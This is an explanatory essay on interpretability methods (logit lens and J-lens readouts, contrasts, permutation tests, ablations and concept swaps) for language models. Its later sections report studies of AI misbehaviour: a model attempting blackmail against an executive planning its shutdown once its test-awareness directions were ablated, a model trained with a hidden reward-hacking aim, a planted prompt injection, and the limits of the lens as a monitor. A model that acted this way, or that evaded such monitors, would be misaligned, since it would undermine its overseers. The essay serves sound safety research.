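| Calculation | Result for the animal table | Cancels token baselines | Cancels shifts of a whole condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row winners | 1 of 4 | No | Yes |
| Column winners | 4 of 4 | Yes | No |
| Row and column means subtracted | 1.125 against −0.375 | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise contrast | 3 for every pair | Yes | Yes |
| Diagonal minus off-diagonal mean | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
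| Neutral-prompt baseline subtracted | 1.5 against 0 | Yes | No |

Centring makes every cell depend on the other conditions. With only "dog" and "cat", suppose the dog instruction adds 4 to the "dog" score and the cat instruction does nothing. The dog row is then 9, 3 and the cat row is 5, 3. After centring, both diagonal cells are 1 and both other cells are −1, so the cat instruction appears to work as well as the dog instruction. The pairwise contrast has the same limitation, because its value of 4 doesn't show which instruction was responsible.

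Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, demonstrated this with simulated brain scans. Responses to faces correlated at 0.7 between two halves of the data, and all the other correlations, including houses with houses, were 0.3. After they subtracted each half's mean response, the face-face and house-house correlations were positive and equal. They accept that researchers can still conclude that the two conditions differ, but not that the response to houses is reliable. They generally recommend leaving the mean in.

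*Simple but robust improvement in multivoxel pattern classification* (Lee and Kable, 2018) is more favourable to centring. Lee and Kable found that common ways of estimating brain responses make the average level drift from one scanning run to the next, and that subtracting each run's mean significantly improves classification. These results are compatible, because classification only requires the conditions to differ. In a lens table, centring is appropriate for claiming that the readout distinguishes the animals, but a claim about one animal needs a baseline from outside the table.

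Neutral prompts provide such a baseline. Subtracting their logits (5, 3, 1 and 0) from every row leaves 1.5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and adding another animal doesn't affect the result. The method assumes that the neutral prompts differ from the experimental ones only in the feature under test. If they never mention animals, all four baselines may be too low, which would make every cell appear to show an effect. It is safest to use many neutral prompts with the same template as the experimental ones, because an error in one token's baseline affects its whole column.

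All these repairs assume that baselines and shifts combine by addition. If a lens skips the final normalisation, a hidden state with a larger norm may multiply the logits in its condition instead. Suppose the instructions do nothing, but the fox row has doubled from 5, 3, 1, 0 to 10, 6, 2, 0. The contrast between "dog" and "fox" is then 5 + 0 − 0 − 10 = −5 instead of 0.

Noise that differs between conditions is less of a problem for logits than for distances. Nili and colleagues consider two conditions with the same average response, only one of which is noisy. Repeated measurements of the noisy condition differ, so the average distance within conditions is about 0.71 when the distance between them is 1. The index is therefore positive even though the average responses are the same. Noise is as likely to raise a logit as to lower it, so it doesn't bias the contrast.

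### Why logits are better than ranks here

Sums and differences work for logits because the same effect changes a token's logit by the same amount wherever the token starts. Ranks don't have this property. Suppose the model has 50,000 tokens whose logits follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The effect of 1.5 logits then changes the ranks of the four animals as follows.

| Token | Rank without the instruction | Rank with it | Places gained | Fall in log₁₀ rank |
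|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 22 | 1 | 21 | 1.3 |
| cat | 1,140 | 68 | 1,070 | 1.2 |
| owl | 12,600 | 2,400 | 10,200 | 0.7 |
| fox | 25,000 | 7,900 | 17,100 | 0.5 |

"Owl" and "fox" account for 96% of the places gained, so a difference of mean ranks would depend almost entirely on the two tokens that started lowest. Log ranks are much better, but they still make the effect on "dog" look more than twice as large as the effect on "fox". If a tool provides only ranks, log ranks are the better choice for these sums. If it also provides logits, the researcher can calculate the contrasts from those and report the ranks next to them.

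### Corrections from machine translation

Machine translation researchers met the dominant-token problem when they began translating words by comparing vectors. To translate an English word into Italian, they mapped its vector into the space of Italian word vectors and chose the nearest one, which corresponds to picking the row winner. Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, found that certain Italian entries were close to far too many English words. One of these hubs, the date "11/09/2002", was among the 20 nearest neighbours of 110 English words and was the nearest to "backwardness".

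Dinu and colleagues fixed this by reversing the query. For each Italian word, they ranked all the English words by similarity. They then translated each English word as the Italian word in whose ranking it placed highest, breaking ties by similarity. With 5,000 training pairs, accuracy on 1,500 test words rose from 30.3% to 37.7%, and "backwardness" was correctly translated as "arretratezza". The correction needs other English words for comparison, so they added 20,000 untranslated ones. With only one English word it changes nothing, just as a table with one condition can't show whether "dog" scores highest in every condition.

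In the animal table, the reversed query scores 4 of 4. If the fox instruction also raises every token by 4, the reversed query still scores 3 of 4, because it uses the full order of the conditions in each column, not just the top one. The two directions can also give different accuracies in translation, so *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) computes both.

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, correct both sides at once with a measure called cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS:

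CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r(x) is the average similarity of the English word x to its ten nearest Italian neighbours, and r(y) is the average similarity of the Italian word y to its ten nearest English neighbours. A word that is close to many others gets a large deduction. CSLS raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% for English to Spanish and from 22.1% to 29.3% for English to Esperanto. Using 5 or 50 neighbours instead of ten made almost no difference.

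CSLS doesn't fully cancel a token's additive baseline, although it resembles subtracting row and column means. Its first term counts the baseline twice, and the formula subtracts it only once. On the animal table, with two neighbours instead of ten, CSLS corrects "cat" but not "owl" or "fox", and scores 2 of 4. Full centring works better for a small table of logits.

CSLS isn't guaranteed to help, even in translation-like tasks. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports better top-1 accuracy with it, but *ADELT* (2023), which matches function names between programming frameworks, tested it and doesn't use it.

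### Two against two

*Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns* (Mitchell, Shinkareva et al., 2008) used the sign of a pairwise contrast as its test. The researchers scanned nine people looking at 60 nouns with pictures and trained a model on 58 of the nouns to predict brain activity from word statistics. The model then predicted the scans for the other two. A prediction counted as a success if the predicted scans matched the real ones better in the correct pairing than in the swapped one. The success rate averaged 77% over all 1,770 pairs and nine people, compared with 50% by chance.

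The test improves on counting row winners because a prediction that resembles every scan raises the scores of the correct and swapped pairings equally. All six pairs in the animal table would be successes. But the test keeps only the sign of each contrast, so a contrast of 0.01 counts as much as one of 3. Nili and colleagues reject the sign test for the same reason when they compare results across people.

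The number of pairs also makes the sample look larger than it is. Each noun appears in 59 of the 1,770 pairs, so one unusual scan affects many of them. Mitchell and colleagues compared their results with those of randomly generated models and found that one person's score had to reach 62% to be significant. If the pairs had been independent, about 52% would have been enough.

### Four labels still allow only 24 permutations

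Replacing a count with a continuous statistic recovers effects that a dominant token hides, but four conditions can still be labelled in only 24 ways. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/24, or about 0.042, however large the average contrast is. The program must count the original labelling as one of the 24. Nili and colleagues give a formula that counts only relabellings with a strictly higher value, which leaves the original out. With thousands of relabellings this makes little difference, but it would give the animal table an impossible p-value of 0.

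Permutation tests in other fields have the same limit. *EEG Evidence Reveals Zolpidem-Related Alterations and Prognostic Value in Disorders of Consciousness* had only 16 permutations for its comparisons within small groups of patients. The lowest possible p-value was 0.059, so no result could have been significant at 0.05. *A Tool for Brain-Wide Quantitative Analysis of Molecular Data* requires at least three mice per group because a test at the 0.05 threshold needs at least 20 permutations.

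Running more prompts in each condition shows how steady the effect is across wordings. If a researcher uses each of 20 wordings for all four animals, the result is 20 tables, and the spread of their contrasts measures that steadiness. To test a claim about these four animals only, the researcher can shuffle the labels separately within each wording, and just two wordings allow 24², or 576, combined relabellings. Extra wordings provide no information about other animals, so a claim about animals in general needs more animals, and the shuffle still has to keep the wordings for each animal together.

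### Confounds that survive the arithmetic

Centring and contrasts isolate a rise in one token that is specific to one condition, whatever its cause. The most obvious confound is a prompt that contains its own target word, as described earlier. In *Was it owl a dream*, telling a model to like dolphins raised the logit-lens score for "dolphin", but the instruction itself named the animal, which could explain the rise.

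A researcher can name all four animals in every prompt, and can also run a second table in which each prompt mentions its animal but the task doesn't involve it. If mentioning the animal alone raises the matching token's logit by 1.2 and the full instruction raises it by 1.5, only 0.3 can be attributed to the model's response to the instruction. A study of fine-tuned models can avoid naming the target. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, so the prompts couldn't explain why "cat" appeared in the readout.

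Related tokens create a different problem because they tend to rise together. In that study's example, "tiger" and "kitty" appeared alongside "cat". The unembedding matrix may be part of the reason. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) broke this matrix down into its main directions in three models and found that many of the directions correspond to groups of similar tokens, including one group in GPT-OSS-120B containing only numbers. A hidden state that moves along such a direction raises the whole group.

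Suppose a lens can distinguish pets from wild animals but can't distinguish animals within either group. The dog and cat instructions each raise both "dog" and "cat" by 1.5, and the owl and fox instructions do the same for "owl" and "fox". The contrast is then 3 for each of the four pairs that mix a pet with a wild animal, but 0 for dog against cat and for owl against fox. The average over all six pairs is 2, even though the lens fails on every pair within a category. Researchers should therefore report contrasts within categories separately. When Mitchell and colleagues considered only pairs from the same category, accuracy fell from 77% to 62%, so part of the overall score came from telling categories apart.

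Choosing the layer with the best-looking table can also produce a convincing diagonal. If all four tokens are equally likely to win each row, a table has three or more hits by luck about 5% of the time. Over 20 layers, the chance that at least one table does would be about 65% if the layers were independent. In practice it is lower, but still well above 5%. Centring doesn't help, because the researcher has selected the layer where noise favoured the matching cells.

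If the researcher can't choose the layer on separate prompts, the permutation test can include the search over layers. For each of the 24 relabellings, the researcher applies the same labels at every layer and keeps the highest contrast across layers, then compares the observed maximum with these 24 values. Logits may vary more in some layers than in others, so the researcher should first divide each layer's contrasts by their standard deviation over the relabellings to keep the layer with the largest logits from determining the result.

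## Testing whether the model uses what was read

A readout can pass every check so far and still show information that later layers don't use. On a riddle about a spider, for example, "spider" may rank near the top while control tokens such as "beetle" don't. To test whether later layers use this information, an investigator has to change the part of the hidden state that the lens displays as "spider", let the model finish its computation, and see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

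### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which a concept was similarly readable across several tasks, but only some of them depended on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read passages whose language was obvious but never named. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared among the J-lens's top three tokens at similar rates whatever the task. The researchers then swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one at the positions of the question. Asked to name the language, the model now answered "French", and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The pattern held across eight passages.

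The other experiment used passages with line breaks at a fixed width. The model has to track the length of each line to continue such a passage, and it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the J-lens's top three tokens anywhere in the example prompt. When the researchers asked for the line length instead, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. Swapping the numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but didn't move the line breaks in the continuation task. Results were similar across 11 passages.

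The failed swap shows only that the line breaks don't depend on those directions. The line breaks show that the model had the information in some other form, so a poor rank is not evidence that the model lacks a piece of information or doesn't use it.

### A correct count and a wrong answer

A readout can also show the correct answer when the model's output is wrong. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to complete 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models usually answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

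To test whether the hidden states contained the correct count, Datta and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input. At the last token of the word, the probes were over 80% accurate in most layers, even on words they had not been trained on. They could decode the count whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

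The researchers then used the logit lens on about 100 wrongly answered prompts. At each layer, they subtracted the correct count's probability from the probability of the model's eventual answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last layer's MLP, 9 in the last layer's attention and 8 in its MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all the late growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. Datta and colleagues conclude that late components suppress the correct answer.

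The growing gap is weaker evidence of suppression than it seems. If, to use invented numbers, the probability of the correct count rose from 5% to 30% while that of the wrong one rose from 6% to 60%, the gap would grow from 1 point to 30 even though the correct count had become six times as probable. The wrong count also has to end up ahead, because the researchers selected prompts that the model got wrong. Plotting the correct count's logit alongside those of unrelated tokens would show whether it falls.

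Datta and colleagues found some independent support by copying activations from a normal prompt into one with a different word or letter. Doing this for one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B made the model favour the correct answer less, by about 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts.

Each probe learns whatever combination of entries best predicts the count, and the model may never use that combination. So the study is better evidence that the count can be decoded early than that the model computes an answer and then overrides it. The study still gives lens users a reason not to dismiss a middle-layer readout just because it disagrees with the output.

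### Removing or exchanging a direction

The simplest intervention is steering, which adds a multiple of a token's lens vector, v, to the hidden state. Ablation removes the part of the state that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v / v · v) v

A swap exchanges one concept for another in four steps:

1. Find the amounts of the two lens vectors, say "spider" and "ant", that together come closest to the hidden state.
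2. Exchange the two amounts.
3. Add back the rest of the state, unchanged.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the original.

In symbols,

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V†h

where the columns of V are the two lens vectors, V† is its pseudoinverse (the matrix that finds the best-fitting amounts), c holds those amounts, and σ exchanges them.

In this invented example, the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the hidden state is (3.3, 0.4, 2.0). The state is the sum of 3 times "spider", 0.5 times "ant", and a remainder of (0, 0, 2.0). The swap changes the amounts to 0.5 for "spider" and 3 for "ant". The scores are unnormalised dot products.

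| | Hidden state | "spider" score | "ant" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3.3, 0.4, 2.0) | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| After ablating "spider" | (0, 0.4, 2.0) | 0 | 0.32 |
| After the swap | (2.3, 2.4, 2.0) | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Ablating "spider" also removes most of the score for "ant", because the two vectors overlap. If the output changes, a related concept might be responsible, so the investigator should also ablate "beetle" and check that the effect is smaller. Making a change of the same size along a random direction tests whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

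Neither intervention changes the third entry. If the model keeps another copy of "spider" there, the output may not change even though the model uses the concept. The invited reviewer of the J-lens paper also pointed out that a lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, so an ablation removes only part of the concept. Stronger steering can compensate, but it also amplifies the error in the vector.

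Doubling the strength of the swap has a similar drawback, because it may create a state unlike any that the model normally produces. In the example, it would change the amount of "spider" to −2 and the amount of "ant" to 5.5, which is larger than either original amount.

### Comparing the lenses by their effects

Gurnee and colleagues used both interventions to compare the three lenses. On multi-hop questions, ablating the J-lens vector for the unstated intermediate answer changed the output distribution about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector, measured by KL divergence. They report ablating at the readout position in the main text but at all positions in a caption, so anyone repeating the test should try both.

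The ablation result doesn't show that the output changed in a meaningful way. Ablation removes the part of the state that lies along a direction, and removing a larger part tends to disturb the output more, whatever the direction represents. Swaps are a more demanding test because they have to produce a particular new answer. J-lens swaps produced that answer substantially more often than swaps with the other two lenses in all three sizes of Claude model tested.

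A broader ablation showed that some tasks depend on these directions much more than others. At every position, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the unmodified model's ten most likely output tokens, so that they wouldn't simply be deleting the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near-perfect to near zero, while multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. The ablation affected maths problems much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from the text.

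### When the swapped word is the answer

In the simplest swap experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The model chose soccer. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made it answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, the swapped-in item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

They also tested a concept vector made without the lens. They asked the model to tell them about a concept, recorded the hidden state just before it answered, and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder.

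| What they swapped | New item in the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-lens part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The J-lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance. The rest of the vector had a small effect, but its success rate fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values throughout the run. Its effect had therefore depended on later layers turning it back into a J-lens direction.

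This is good evidence that a small part of the vector controls what the model reports, but much of the result follows from how the lens works. A J-lens vector is by definition a direction that tends to make the model output a word, so adding the one for "Rugby" should make "Rugby" likelier. The remainder has had such directions removed, so it should have less effect. The researchers also rescaled every change to the same size, although the J-lens part of the original concept vector is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The 59% and 5% results therefore compare the two parts at equal strength rather than at their natural sizes.

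### When the answer is a different word

The objection is much weaker when the correct answer after the swap is not the word swapped in. One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the top output from "8" to "6", and making "ant" likelier would not by itself make the model output "6". Across 50 such prompts, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the appropriate new answer was the top output in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

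However, the "ant" vector might already contain some of the "6" vector. The reviewer considered a similar explanation for a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for Frenchness, which the model combines with a direction for capital cities. The model could then answer without identifying France as a separate step.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediates with swapping the answers at different depths. If the intermediate swap worked only because the intermediates contained the answers, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. The reviewer found this convincing, although the two swaps were about equally effective for some prompts in his own team's reproduction on Qwen3.6-27B.

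Another experiment applied the same swap to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. It failed mostly where the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present in the hidden state. The model may still have used the number in the trials with numbers, since it may represent small numbers along other directions.

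Gurnee and colleagues also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. Swapping the J-lens part of these vectors changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 60% for the J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, but in only 6% when the researchers held the amounts along the J-lens directions fixed. So some of the information that drives the answer can be undetectable with the lens at one layer and reach the J-lens directions only at a later one.

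The reviewer found three other cases especially persuasive. In a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned last word "fight" for "light" changed the word before it from "coming" to "morning", so the model had used the planned rhyme to choose an earlier word. In a game with two options, the model read in the prompt that its last choice had made it happy or sad, and swapping the directions for repeating and switching reversed its next choice. In the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the readout in the order the model would need them. Interventions that used average differences between hidden states instead of a lens had effects at the same depths.

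In one experiment, ablating a word's vector made the model more likely to say that word, which is the clearest evidence that the vector doesn't simply push the model toward the word. The model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, and had to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Ablating the "France" vector in the early part of the J-lens's useful range made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake, but barely affected its ability to name France when asked to. In late layers, ablating the vector made "France" less likely in both tasks. The researchers kept only 63 items on which the model had done both tasks well before ablation, so any disturbance was likely to reduce performance somewhat, but ablating another country's vector had a much smaller effect. The model therefore seems to use an early representation of "France" to avoid the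 word and a later one to say it.

### Interventions on long answers

When the model writes several paragraphs, an intervention can change its behaviour just by changing which words it writes. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the scenario as a test. The researchers ablated the directions for these and related words and ran each of six prompts 30 times.

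| | Unmodified | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model wrote that this was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour. They note that the model still refused in most of the ablated runs, often on ethical grounds.

The reviewer was more hesitant, because ablating the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to write "fake". If the model never writes that the scenario is a test, its written reasoning may then lead to a different decision. The effect could therefore come from the written text, regardless of what the model had recognised silently. A useful control would ban the same words from the output while leaving the hidden states unchanged.

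The reviewer still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If each of those runs had the ablated model's 7% chance of blackmail, the chance of seeing no attempts would be only about 2%. But this calculation treats the runs as independent, and they came from just six prompts.

Ablating the same directions in a comparison model can show whether the ablation makes models worse in general. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted and asked for them, which lowered its dishonesty score on uninterrupted tasks from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. The same ablation left the model without this training at 0.25, so it didn't make models dishonest in general. On a second benchmark,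 the ablation also made the model without this training worse, from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the trained model's rise from 0.05 to 0.23 may not be specific to what it had learned. Neither comparison resolves the reviewer's concern about written words.

### Finding hypotheses or confirming them

Auditors try to discover whether a model has aims or reasons that its answers don't reveal. In one case, an automated auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them without saying why. At a position inside the results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "prompt" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took them for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate it). The reviewer wrote that he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading.

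Training had given another model a hidden aim of exploiting biases in the system that scored its answers. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" in this model's top 25 tokens even for unrelated requests. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without that training, or when the logit lens was applied to the trained model. This result also impressed the reviewer, but he cautioned that such training may make a model represent its narrow subject all the time, which real hidden aims might not do.

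Overall, he thinks the J-lens is clearly useful for generating hypotheses and less useful for confirming them, and he asked for more data on false positives. Gurnee and colleagues also do not claim it is sufficient for monitoring. A well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-lens directions, as the line breaks did, and a plan might involve concepts that no single token expresses.

The detector test described earlier, from a user's forum comment, bears on this disagreement. The J-lens did better than a word-count classifier at spotting hint-following answers (0.746 against 0.690), but not by enough to meet the user's own standard. The user also tried prompts with no hint, keeping the labels from the hinted versions, so there was nothing hidden to detect. The lens scored 0.591, which the user described as chance. But the reported interval, 0.532 to 0.659, excludes 0.5, so the lens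 may have picked up something about the questions themselves. This is one unreviewed test on one model, and it supports using the lens to suggest explanations more than treating its results as conclusive.

A larger test in the J-lens paper shows how quickly false positives can accumulate. Gurnee and colleagues scored positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6 by how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over 100 unrelated words. They compared the scores with results from another tool, which uses a trained model to describe hidden states in sentences. That tool had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. A flagged position scored higher than an unflagged one 85.3% of the time.

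Alarms based on this score would be less reliable than that suggests, because flagged positions are very rare. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the 198 would also catch about 6,500 of the others. Only about 1.5% of the alarms would then match the other tool's verdict, though some of the rest might be real cases that the other tool missed. A score like this can help an auditor decide which transcripts to read first, but a single alarm would be very weak evidence.

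### Results from one model may not carry over

How often an intervention succeeds depends on the model, as the swap rates for Haiku and Sonnet show. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the J-lens results on Qwen3.6-27B. They also found that Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared in the readout when a sentence was ambiguous. Steering the model away from these tokens made it worse at working out the context. The team calls this result preliminary, because steering can also impair a model in ways unrelated to the concept. Most English vocabularies have no single token for such a phrase, so the same lens could miss a similar process in another model.

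The character-counting study also found differences between models, even though the two it compared in most detail were similar in size and failed at the same task. In Qwen, the late growth of the gap came from several components, while in Llama it came almost entirely from one. An investigator who has shown that a direction matters in one model therefore has to repeat the intervention in another before making the same claim about it.

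### Matching the wording to the evidence

The table uses the spider question to show how strong a claim each kind of result can support. The results are invented, except for the change from "8" to "6".

| Result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| "Spider" has rank 3 under the J-lens at a layer chosen beforehand | "Spider" is decodable from this hidden state |
| It also ranks far lower on matched prompts about other animals, and "beetle" ranks low on all of them | The readout is specific to prompts that imply a spider |
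| Ablating "spider" lowers the probability of "8" much more than ablating "beetle" does | The model's answer depends on this direction |
| Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes "8" to "6", and similar swaps work on other prompts | The model uses this direction to represent the animal when it answers questions about legs |
| The swap has no effect | We found no evidence that the model uses this direction for this task |

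A claim that a model uses a direction should specify the task, the model and the range of layers, because the same direction can matter when the model names a language but not when it writes in that language. Claiming that the model doesn't use the concept at all would require much more evidence than a failed swap, since the concept may also lie along directions that the lens can't display.
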